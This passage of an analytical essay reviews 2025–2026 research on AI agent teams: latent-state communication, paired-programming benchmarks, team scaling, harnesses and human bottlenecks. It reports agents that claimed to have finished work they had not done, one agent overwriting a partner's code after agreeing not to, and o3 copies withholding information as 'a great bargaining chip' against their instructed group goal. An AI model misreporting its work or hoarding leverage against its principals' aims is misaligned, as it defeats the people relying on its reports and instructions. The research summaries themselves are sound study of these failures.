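Patel considers the ability to evolve the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that the best corporations can't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, whom nobody can copy. The owner of a firm made of software could run a hundred versions of it, close the worst and copy the best. This requires a reliable measure of success, for which Patel uses profit and loss, but it doesn't require clever workers, since bacteria evolve too. Engineers can already do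 the same with a small team of agents if the task has a clear score. But cloning an entire firm requires AI workers that can do every job in it, which is close to the definition of AGI.

### Exchanging internal states instead of text

Patel expects AI workers to send one another their internal states, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". A language model writes one token at a time, and the text doesn't show which other tokens it could have chosen or how probable they were. Liu estimates that one token can carry at most 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits.

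In Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, each agent reasons by feeding its final internal state back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, instead of writing text. It then passes its whole KV cache to the next agent, which continues as if it had done those steps itself. Only the last agent writes text. The agents are copies of one model and need no extra training. Across nine sets of test questions, agents working in a chain were on average 2.8 per cent more accurate than the same team exchanging text. When several specialists reported to a summariser, the average gain was 4.6 per cent. Both arrangements were about four times as fast as their text versions.

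The LatentMAS chain is faster than a chain of agents that exchange text mostly because its agents don't write to each other, and exchanging text is slow to begin with. On difficult science questions, a single model with 8 billion weights scored 39.9 per cent in 813 seconds. A chain of agents exchanging text scored 43.4 per cent in 5,771 seconds, and the LatentMAS chain scored 45.5 per cent in 854 seconds.

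Fu and colleagues connected pairs of different models without changing either model's weights. Both models process the question, and a small trained network converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and adds it to the second's own cache. When paired with each of three other models, a model of 0.6 billion weights scored 3.1 to 5.4 points higher on average than it did with written notes, and it answered 1.5 to 14 times as fast. The largest speed-up came with a partner that did not follow instructions and wrote at great length.

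An AI system doesn't need general intelligence to pass part of its internal state to another system. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a chess engine that passes 32 pieces of its internal state to a language model with 14 billion weights. Both are far below human-level general intelligence. In one test of predicting play, the language model matched 52.7 per cent of the moves using only these pieces, and 53.3 per cent when the engine also supplied text. Without the text, though, it occasionally lost track of the board.

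### Do the receivers use what they receive?

The receiving model can score better without using the content of the message. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, it gained 11 points on average when paired with a different model and 9.5 when paired with a copy of itself, which had the same knowledge. Most of the gain therefore came from training the connection and from the extra processing.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (*When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, 2026) tested LatentMAS by giving each receiver the cache from a different question. On ordinary school mathematics, science and medical questions, this changed the accuracy of Qwen3 models by at most 1.5 points. In the medical test, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping it lowered accuracy by only 0.4. The receiver evidently needed a normal-looking cache, but it made little difference which question the cache came from.

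Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that the cache's content mattered more on harder mathematics. A cache from the same problem raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points, and a cache from another problem raised it by 8.3, so 6.7 points depended on the content.

On most of these questions, the receiver could have worked out the answer alone. Members of a real team know different things, so Cheng and colleagues also built a test in which only the sender saw a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word. The receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the relevant cache from LatentMAS, a Qwen3 model answered correctly every time. With a cache about irrelevant facts, it was correct 23 to 25 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Fu and colleagues' released system did no better than guessing even with the relevant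 cache. So internal states can carry facts between models, but a good score on ordinary questions doesn't show that they did.

The receivers also often used a wrong cache as if it were right. When Cheng and colleagues gave them a cache from the wrong list, about 64 per cent of their answers were correct for that list instead. Sending an internal state takes almost no ability, but recognising a wrong one takes some, as it does with a written message.

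There are practical limits too. The models usually have to be identical or need a trained translator between them, and their operators need access to the internals. Customers who reach a commercial model over the internet often lack this access, and *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) suggests a substitute for them, which converts the model's text into a list of numbers and sends that. Caches are also large. According to Liu, sending one saves time only if

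time saved > set-up time + S/B + translation time + insertion time

where S is the size of the cache and B is the speed of the connection. The cache grows with every token, so copies on distant machines may do better with text.

Text already gives AI workers most of the gain in speed. In the earlier example of a worker who spends 40 per cent of the time communicating, making communication ten times faster multiplied output by 1.56. Making it four times faster again would raise that only to 1.64. Exchanging internal states would help much more than this only if it prevented serious misunderstandings, and experiments so far provide little evidence on whether it does.

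Patel himself suggests in a footnote that AI workers may do better to keep communicating in tokens, though not necessarily in human language, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress what it knows into something useful, much as a good manager makes people keep their reports simple. In *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, Li, An and Du (2026) passed on only 10 to 20 per cent of the part of each LatentMAS cache that came from the agent's instructions, and accuracy stayed close to that of the full system and sometimes exceeded it. This may be weaker support for Patel than it seems, because their tests included the kinds of question on which Cheng and colleagues could swap the entire cache without much harm. Text also makes the work easier to oversee, because people can read it.

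### How much ability each advantage needs

The placings in this table are judgements from the evidence above, since nobody has measured the thresholds directly. The table doesn't show how much each advantage matters. Pooling everything a million copies learn at work could matter more than all the advantages that need little ability.

| Advantage | Ability needed | In use by 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a trained model | Little | Yes |
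| Working fast and without rest on short tasks | Little | Yes |
| Loading another copy's cache of a shared document | Little | Yes |
| Passing on trained skills by copying weights, merging or distillation | Little | Yes |
| Having no career or department to protect | Little | Yes |
| Exchanging internal states | Little to send, some to spot errors | In experiments with small open models |
| Writing and using a shared record | Some | Yes, with errors |
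| Working unattended for long periods | Some, rising with the length of the task | Partly |
| Pursuing the aim that people intended | Some | Partly |
| Pooling what copies learn on the job | Perhaps about human level | Only through notes and retraining |
| Running a whole firm through copies of one manager | About human level | No |
| Cloning a whole firm | About human level | No |

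## Do today's AI agents divide work and communicate better than people?

Today's AI agents mostly divide work and communicate worse than people. In the most direct comparison so far, pairs of human programmers completed about three times as many shared tasks as pairs of AI agents. Agents do better when engineers give them a leader and a common record of the work, and by mid-2026 well-organised pairs of agents slightly outperformed a single agent. But human teams already use nearly everything that helped the agents, such as task lists, shared files and written rules.

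### Sharing a programming job

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents could share a programming job. Each of its 652 tasks involves adding two new features to one of 12 open-source libraries. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines each, and compatible, but they usually require changes to the same parts of the code. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked on a private copy of the code for up to 100 actions. It could message its partner at any time. Software then merged the two sets of changes, and a small model resolved trivial conflicts such as different indentation. The pair succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

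When two GPT-5 agents or two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each wrote one of two features, they succeeded about 25 per cent of the time. A single agent that wrote both features succeeded roughly twice as often.

The January 2026 version of Khatua and colleagues' paper only asserted that people gain from working in teams. For the version they presented in October, they also had pairs of human developers work under the same constraints as the agents. The people solved 9 out of 10 tasks and the agents 3 out of 10.

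The people may have been better programmers, which could explain some of that difference. Comparing how much each group lost by splitting the work helps separate method from ability. Splitting reduced the agents' successes by about half. It reduced the people's by at most a tenth, even if a lone developer would have solved all 10 tasks. The best models failed as pairs about half the time even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone, so difficult code wasn't the main reason the agents failed.

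To find the causes, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts. In 42 per cent of them, one agent had clearly said what it was doing, but the other did not take this into account. In 32 per cent, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent, for example, promised to add a check at particular lines and reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not have found out earlier, because neither agent could see the other's copy of the code. In the remaining 26 per cent, communication itself broke down, for instance when an agent did not answer a direct question.

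Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from a university institute that helped fund the research, describes one such failure. An agent warned its partner not to add a section of code that both needed, because this would cause a clash. The partner replied in detail that it would add the whole section, then overwrote the first agent's work.

Some agents used as much as 20 per cent of their actions to send messages, whereas the Microsoft developers whom Kumar and colleagues surveyed spent about 12 per cent of their time on communication and meetings. Yet pairs that could send messages did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. Messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent's first message set out a plan, the two sets of changes conflicted in 29 per cent of tasks, compared with 52 per cent otherwise. But code can merge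 cleanly and still not work. For example, one pair agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

Larger groups did worse still. In a small trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. If each extra agent also added a feature that had to work, success would fall even if the agents didn't interfere with one another. For example, if each agent got its own part right 83 per cent of the time, all of them would succeed 69 per cent of the time in a pair, 57 per cent in a group of three and 47 per cent in a group of four. The measured fall was steeper, so the extra agents probably did interfere with one another.

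### Agents that kept information to themselves

Copies of one model have no careers to protect, so they might at least help one another when they lose nothing by it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with teams of ten copies. Each task required four of a hundred pieces of information, and other agents usually held most of those four. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could request information without penalty and lost nothing by sharing it, because the sender kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

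A perfect team would ask for and share information in one round and submit the finished tasks in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each would therefore finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in a game of 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, slightly more than 200 because information spreads as agents share it. The table gives the output of five of the eight models as a share of the program's.

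| Model | Unaided | Software made all the requests | Software answered all the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The last two columns test asking and answering separately. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could ask for information and use it. When software did the asking and o3 only had to answer, its teams reached 15 per cent. The obvious interpretation is that o3 was unwilling to share information rather than unable to, and its written reasoning supports this. About 39 per cent of its private notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip".

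The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Unaided, it answered 95 per cent of the requests it received, but its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests automatically. Yadav and colleagues attribute the drop to withholding, but the model may have handled a large number of requests badly.

Simple changes raised o3's output. A bonus for the sender worth a tenth of a task's value nearly tripled it, and a three-step instruction to ask, share and submit raised it by 83 per cent. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half of the possible output.

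The game may have encouraged bargaining, because it gave each agent its own revenue and let it see everyone else's. When Yadav and colleagues hid the comparison, along with some other records, o3's output rose by 22 per cent. An engineer who wants ten copies to work together doesn't need to give them separate earnings. All these models also date from 2025. Still, giving every copy of o3 the same instructions and training wasn't enough to make them pursue the same aim.

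### Which kinds of work divide well

Work on two features in the same code is hard to divide, but other work may be easier. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and agent arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the members debated one another. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct messages between members. Every team had the same total computation as the single agent.

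The table shows how much higher or lower the teams' average scores were, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

| Tasks | One agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Work at a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | −19% | +2% |
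| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | −70% | −39% |

Averaged over all results, teams of agents scored 0.3 per cent lower than single agents. The software and terminal results come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences in them mean little.

The two extremes, a gain of 80.8 per cent on financial analysis and a loss of 70.0 per cent on planning, reflect how easily each task can be divided. To assess a company, one agent can read the news and regulations while another reads the company's official filings and a third studies the effect on its operations. A single agent had to do this research in sequence and explored each part less deeply. In Minecraft, making a wall means looking up a recipe, placing six blocks and pressing a button. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the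 crafting, although the third could have done everything in three steps.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that teams stop helping once one agent alone succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. In their statistical model, the effect of a larger team depends on

0.040 − 0.236 × s

where s is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when s is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of roughly 45 per cent. The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94 per cent of 16 cases on the software and terminal tasks.

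The threshold is imprecise, because the 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155. When Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six sets of tasks, the link between a single agent's score and the benefit of a team was no longer statistically reliable. Office work is an exception to the threshold, since a single agent scored 63 per cent and a decentralised team still did slightly better.

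Part of the pattern comes from the scoring. Scores are capped at 100 per cent, so a team can improve on a score of 35 per cent by up to 186 per cent, but on a score of 63 per cent by at most 59 per cent. The cap would make gains shrink as single agents improved, even if teams organised themselves just as well. But it can't explain the losses in Minecraft, where the single agent failed 43 per cent of the tasks and every kind of team failed more.

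The results are also limited because the comparison used equal computation. That is the right comparison for measuring method, since the method multiplier also holds computation fixed. But an owner who runs four copies usually wants to use four times as much computing power, and a test in which four agents share one agent's budget doesn't measure what that would achieve. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt.

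Teams used much of this budget to talk. A single agent took about 7 turns and a centralised team about 28. Across arrangements, the number of turns for n agents grew roughly in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.72, so doubling a large team would more than triple its turns. Turns grew almost as steeply as conversations do when everyone in a human group talks to everyone else.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53 per cent rate for single agents. Centralised teams failed 54 per cent, so a central checker removed nearly all the extra failures, but the team still did no better than one agent.

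### Newer models and better-organised teams

Engineers built better models during 2026 and found better ways to organise them. In May, CooperBench (2026) repeated its full test of paired programming tasks with GPT-5.5.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents with a shared code repository | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member, with a task list and shared notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
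| The same, without a set procedure for using them | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

A pair of GPT-5.5 agents did only slightly worse than one agent when they had a shared repository, which let each fetch the other's changes. Pairs in the January paper had succeeded half as often as one agent. The repository probably accounts for much of this improvement. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, one agent passed 24 of 50 tasks, pairs that could only exchange messages passed 13, and pairs with a shared repository passed 28.

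Newer agents were still poor at working together through messages alone. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 agents on 47 of the tasks. One agent passed 26 and an ordinary pair passed 13, so pairing again halved the number of successes, even with a newer model than those in the January paper. They also classed 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, so comparisons between arrangements are more trustworthy than the success rates.

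Shared notes and a task list mattered more to a team of GPT-5.5 agents than the set procedure for using them. With all three, the team passed 31 of 50 tasks. It passed 15 without the notes and 20 without the task list, but 35 without the procedure, which mostly made the lead agent keep asking the other agent to mark its work as finished.

Having a lead helped because one agent was then responsible for making the two features fit together. Without a lead, both agents submitted identical code in 32 per cent of tasks. Each had fetched the other's changes, and they had lost one of the two features. But the lead also became a bottleneck. The member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then spent about as long again combining the features and rerunning the tests, so the pair took longer than one agent would have taken to do everything.

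A gain of five or six percentage points over a single agent is modest. CooperBench could not record how many tokens each arrangement used, so the gain may have required extra computation. In a smaller CooperBench run, the gain was only two points, which could easily be due to chance.

Results outside programming are mixed. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of teams that plan physical tasks, average success fell from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 lost relatively little, while one small open model fell from 16.9 to 7.7 per cent. Teams did best when one planner could see every agent's situation. When no planner could, messages made up for only part of the loss.

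*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026) reports more favourable results from games in which partners must work together without having practised together. The most capable agents beat the existing specialised methods in Overcooked V2, where players share a kitchen, and in Yokai, a card game that relies on memory. In Hanabi, where players can see everyone's cards but their own, two agents scored up to 21.93 points, compared with at most 17.5 for earlier systems built on language models, but specialised programs still did better. These games have fixed rules and few possible moves, so an agent can predict its partner more easily than it could when working on a large program.

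### Teams on longer projects

A team building two small features has little opportunity to benefit from its size. In their main study, Du and colleagues had eight-agent teams work on ten larger projects. In five, the agents had to build a program from a bare skeleton, and in the other five they had to repair or extend an existing one. The researchers ran each project with GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for 360 runs in all.

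Du and colleagues grouped related tests into requirements and counted a requirement as met only if the main version of the program passed every test in the group.

| Arrangement | Requirements met | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents who review one another's work | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| Eight agents, with software choosing their next actions | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
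| The same, with rules that the agents propose and adopt | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

All four arrangements left most of the work undone, but every team did better than the single agent. The ordinary team met almost twice as many requirements as the single agent but used 13 times as many tokens. The team with its own rules met 2.4 times as many requirements with 2.1 times the tokens, so it met only slightly more per token. A single agent given as many tokens as the teams might have caught up with them, but Du and colleagues didn't test this.

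The ordinary team again struggled to combine its members' work. In one run, its members approved 168 pieces of work, but only two sets of changes reached the main version. A team with its own rules approved 118 pieces and merged 76 sets of changes. After repeated failures, that team had adopted a rule for changes to how two parts of the program connect. Whoever made such a change had to check it against the written specification and supply up-to-date test results, and the software then blocked changes that broke the rule.

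Ordinary software does much of the organising in this system. It gives each action open to an agent a score u, which reflects things such as progress, the agent's role and its duties under the rules. It then picks an action with probability proportional to

exp(u/τ)

where a smaller τ makes the highest-scoring action more likely. The language model writes the code and the messages, but it doesn't have to decide what to do next. This matters for the timing of gains from method, because engineers can supply such software long before agents are able to organise themselves.

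Du and colleagues also tested how well a team's rules worked for newcomers. They gave fresh GPT-5.6 Terra agents a new project and none of the old team's memories. Without the rules, the newcomers passed 25.4 per cent of the tests. They passed 34.6 per cent with the rules as a document, and 41.2 per cent with software that also enforced them. The three groups used similar numbers of tokens. Unlike the newcomers in Brooks's law, these agents adopted the old team's way of working at once, and nobody had to spend time teaching them.

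In everyday use, agents still interfere with one another. Du and colleagues mention an incident at the AI company Prime Intellect in which a GPT-5.6 Sol agent noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected that its own helper agents had made them. It then told its research advisers to read the code without editing it. Commercial tools have also adopted the lead-and-member arrangement. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams in which one session assigns tasks, coordinates the others and combines their results. As of April 2026, Anthropic still called the feature experimental, left it off by default, and warned of problems with task coordination.

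### One agent or a team?

The programming results are encouraging for the single-worker route but cover only small jobs. One agent succeeded about twice as often as two agents who communicated by message, but the job was to write two 50-line features, which most human programmers would also do alone. The route is valuable only if one system can take on a project that would otherwise need dozens of people, and on Du and colleagues' longer projects the single agent did worst. Those projects may have been too large for one agent, but it also used the fewest tokens, so it may just have stopped too soon.

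The evidence that AI agents gain an advantage by working in teams is weaker. With a lead and a shared record, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents passed about 1.1 times as many tasks as one agent. They took longer and may have used more computation, so this is at best a very small methodological advantage. The main exception is financial analysis, where centralised teams scored 1.8 times as high as one agent with the same computation, although a human team would also divide that work.

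A large improvement can also be misleading if it only repairs a weakness that people don't have. Adding a shared repository raised the agents' successes from 13 to 28, an apparent method multiplier of more than 2, but human programmers have used shared repositories for decades, so the agents were catching up with ordinary practice. The experiment with newcomers comes closer to a real advantage over people. A human newcomer can also read a rulebook, so the relevant gain is the factor of about 1.2 from enforcing the rules automatically. Software companies already automate some of their checks, so even automatic enforcement is not entirely new.

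Most of these experiments left out the methods that only AI systems can use, such as passing on internal states. In the paired programming tasks, by design, neither agent could see the other's feature, and each had to study the code for itself. In practice, an engineer could show both features to one agent, have it read the code and plan the work, and then make two copies of it to write one feature each. Each copy would start out knowing what the other intended to do. This could help a good deal, because mistaken expectations about a partner's work caused 42 per cent of the failures that Khatua and colleagues examined. The copies would still have to tell each other about any departures from the plan.

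## Do gains from better methods shrink or grow as ability rises?

Better methods usually help weak AI models more than strong ones on short, familiar tasks, but strong models often gain more on large, open-ended projects because they can use methods that confuse weak ones. As long as people still have to do part of a project, even a very large improvement in how AI does the rest may not speed up the whole project much.

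### Why gains might shrink

A group can eliminate each source of wasted time only once, and each saving leaves less time to save. People also tend to make the easiest savings first. For example, an engineer improving a team of agents will start with a shared record and a task list, which need only ordinary software, before trying to change how the models exchange internal states.

Weaker workers also make more mistakes for a method to fix. Suppose a checking procedure corrects four out of five errors. A worker who gets 50 of 100 tasks wrong would then get only 10 wrong, so correct results would rise from 50 to 90, a factor of 1.8. For a worker who gets 5 wrong, the same procedure would raise correct results from 95 to 99, a factor of 1.04.

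In programming tests, the gains from better methods shrank as models improved. The software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and how its work is checked. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, compares harnesses for agents that repair software. With GPT-4o, the success rate ranged from 23.2 per cent in the worst harness to 38.8 in the best, a factor of 1.7. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, it ranged from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, a factor of 1.06. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an elaborate harness called OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the advantage of agent teams over single agents also shrank as models improved.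 Engineers had previously needed teams of agents to keep track of long tasks and use tools, but newer models could do both alone.

The 100 per cent cap on scores again explains some of the decline. In the survey's figures, moving from the worst harness to the best removed 20 per cent of GPT-4o's failures and 16 per cent of Opus's, so by that measure the gain hardly shrank.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found little benefit from elaborate harnesses (METR 2026). It estimated the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, counting length as the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code, Anthropic's specialised programming tool, than in a simple loop of acting and looking at the result. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of resamples of the data, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than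 in METR's own harness. METR had seen no major improvement with the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet either, so its tests suggest that these gains were small all along, not that they shrank as models improved.

A good method can sometimes more than make up for a lack of ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and raised its average accuracy from 48.8 to 76.3 per cent. With the best harness, it beat the larger GPT-5.4, which had no harness, on all four tests. This may be weaker evidence for early gains than it appears, because the stronger models could have built some of their own understanding of the tasks into the harnesses. A weak model that had to organise itself might have gained much less.

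Strong models can also absorb methods that used to need a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaced teams with one agent that could call on a library of skills. The agent was about as accurate as the teams and used 54 per cent fewer tokens. That removes the gain from having a team, but the single agent now has a better method of its own. There may be a limit to what a model can absorb. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a model that can carry out each step of a harness may still be unable to do the whole computation by itself, so some of the harness's gains could last until engineers build a larger model.

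### When discussion starts to do harm

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for when agents benefit from discussing their answers. Let p be the share of agents who are right before a round of discussion. Each wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and each right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The round changes the share who are right by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is positive only if p is less than a/(a + b). Suppose discussion corrects 30 per cent of wrong agents and misleads 10 per cent of right ones, which puts the threshold at 75 per cent. Agents who start out right half the time improve to 60 per cent, while agents who start at 90 per cent fall to 84.

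This would explain why teams might stop helping above some level of ability, as Kim and colleagues concluded they do at about 45 per cent. But the formula treats a and b as fixed, and better agents are probably harder to mislead. If discussion misled only 1 per cent of right agents, the threshold would rise to 97 per cent, and the agents who start at 90 per cent would improve to 92. Whether teams keep helping therefore depends on whether agents become harder to mislead quickly enough to offset having fewer errors to correct.

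Some apparent gains from discussion come from extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the model could make several attempts. Across 14 combinations of model and test in one of the studies, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote among five separate answers 74.7 per cent. The vote also used less computation than the debate.

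### Why gains might grow

Many methods work only if the workers are good enough to use them. In Sun, Wang and colleagues' *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), two copies of a model each saw half of a puzzle that one copy could usually solve if it saw everything. Across 11 models, the weakest models' success rate fell by about half when they worked in pairs instead of alone, and this loss shrank steadily as capability rose. Agents in failed pairs often made claims that neither half of the puzzle supported, didn't ask for missing facts, or accepted an answer without working it out again. Instructions aimed at these mistakes also closed a substantial part of the gap, so even weak models could get some of this gain early.

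Checking also takes ability. *Harness-Zero* (2026) had an agent review another agent's steps and replace the ones it thought were wrong. Both agents used the same model. The table compares the results with those of a fixed-code harness.

| Model, strongest first | Change in success from using a reviewing agent |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +1 point |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +4 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −1 point |
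| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −12 points |

The weakest model replaced 66 per cent of the steps it reviewed and did more harm than good. The second-strongest gained the most. The benefit of checking may rise and then fall as ability increases, because checking helps only when the reviewer can recognise errors and the worker makes enough of them. Four models on one test can't establish this, but if it is true, both sides could be right about different stages.

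The size of the job also matters. Hu and colleagues ran ten open models in a simple harness and an elaborate one. The elaborate harness mostly helped weaker models when the job was to repair a fault in existing software, but only the more capable models could reliably use it to write a whole program or solve a practical task with an existing codebase. AI systems take on larger jobs as they improve, so tests on short tasks probably understate how much methods will help later models.

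Weak agents don't always gain from teamwork, even where the early-gains argument predicts they will. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested teams on customer-service tasks and found almost no gains at any level of ability. The one exception, a gain of ten points, appeared only with a different simulated customer. In only two cases was a single agent's success rate clearly below 45 per cent, so the study was a limited test of the prediction about weak agents.

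Whether a gain grows with ability can depend on how researchers measure it. *MECoBench* (2026) tests teams on physical tasks. On the hardest tasks, working together raised the success rate of a model with 32 billion weights from 38.5 to 75.0 per cent, and that of a model with 8 billion weights from 7.7 to 15.4 per cent. The larger model gained almost five times as many percentage points, but both success rates roughly doubled. The method multiplier is a ratio, so by that measure the gain was about the same for both models.

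### People as the bottleneck

Even if weak AI systems could use every method perfectly, most of the effect on finished projects might still come late. Suppose AI takes over a fraction f of a project and, thanks to better methods, does its share m times as fast as people would. People do the rest at their old pace. If the project used to take one year, it now takes (1 − f) + f/m years, so it goes faster by a factor of

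1/((1 − f) + f/m)

This is Amdahl's law again, with the work that people still do in place of the serial part of the job.

| Share of the work AI does | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | 100 |

When AI does half the work on a project that would take people a year, making the AI a hundred times as fast as people instead of ten times barely helps, because people still need half a year for their half.

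On a logarithmic scale, half of the gain has arrived when the project goes √m times as fast. Setting the formula equal to √m and solving for f gives

f = √m/(1 + √m)

which is 59 per cent of the work for m = 2, 76 per cent for m = 10 and 91 per cent for m = 100. So the larger the advantage, the later most of it arrives.

If AI is also faster than people for other reasons, the gain from better methods comes even later. Suppose AI would be ten times as fast as people even if it worked in human ways, and better methods make it ten times faster again. When AI does 90 per cent of the project, better methods make the whole project only 1.7 times faster. They reach half of their eventual effect only when AI does 97 per cent.

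These figures describe whole projects, whereas the method multiplier covers only the work that AI does. AI workers might have a multiplier of 10 on their own share from the start, while the projects they work on go less than twice as fast. The claim about early gains would then be true of the AI's share of the work but not of the whole project. Anyone forecasting the pace of research or the economy needs the figure for whole projects.

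Economists call the tasks that hold back overall output weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that we each have 100 million times as many transistors on our desktop as people had in the 1970s, yet we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that the large gains will not come until machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

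Historical evidence partly supports this. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that American productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. If this is right, giving machines more tasks mattered much more than improving them at a fixed set of tasks. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks firms automated each year, a step the paper itself calls "heroic", and on the assumption that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The history also gives some support to the view that the main advantages come before human-level general intelligence, because the growth came while people still did much of the work.

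Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to people who direct AI agents, who have to tell the agent what they want whenever it can't guess, then check its output and correct its errors. In one simulation, the agent couldn't guess what people wanted in 30 per cent of decisions, and directing it took 0.84 units of human effort per decision. A much better agent, which made fewer mistakes and caught four-fifths of them itself, reduced this to 0.36 units, of which 0.30 went on instructions. With either agent, doubling the size of a project doubled the human effort.

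However, Liang assumed that the better agent was no better at guessing what people wanted. In another of his simulations, an agent that could infer 99 per cent of what people wanted reduced human effort from 1.05 units to 0.06. He also notes that an agent that learned during the project would need fewer instructions over time. How long people remain a bottleneck therefore depends largely on how soon AI systems learn what people want.

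### Ways around the bottleneck

The simple formula assumes that people wait while AI does its share, but in practice they could start on the next project. If people and AI both work all the time, speed depends only on whichever takes longer to finish its share. With m = 10 and AI doing 90 per cent of the work, output then rises 10-fold instead of 5.3-fold. But the gain still comes late. Half of it, measured on a log scale, arrives only once AI does 68 per cent of the work, compared with 76 per cent under the simple formula. For m = 100, the figure falls only from 91 to 90 per cent.

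People can also use the time they save to do their remaining tasks better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. Suppose the value of a report is the quality of its research multiplied by the quality of its writing, and each is 0.8. If AI takes over the research at the same quality, and the writer uses the extra time to raise the writing to 0.95, the report is worth 19 per cent more. A formula that counts only speed misses this gain, because the report may take as long as before.

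Freed time may add little output, though, if the remaining work gets steeply harder. Yudkowsky imagines meals of a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of effort, the first hot dog takes one, and each further hot dog takes one more than the last. Nine meals take 54 units, 45 of them for the hot dogs. If a machine made the buns without any effort, the same 54 units still wouldn't produce a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55.

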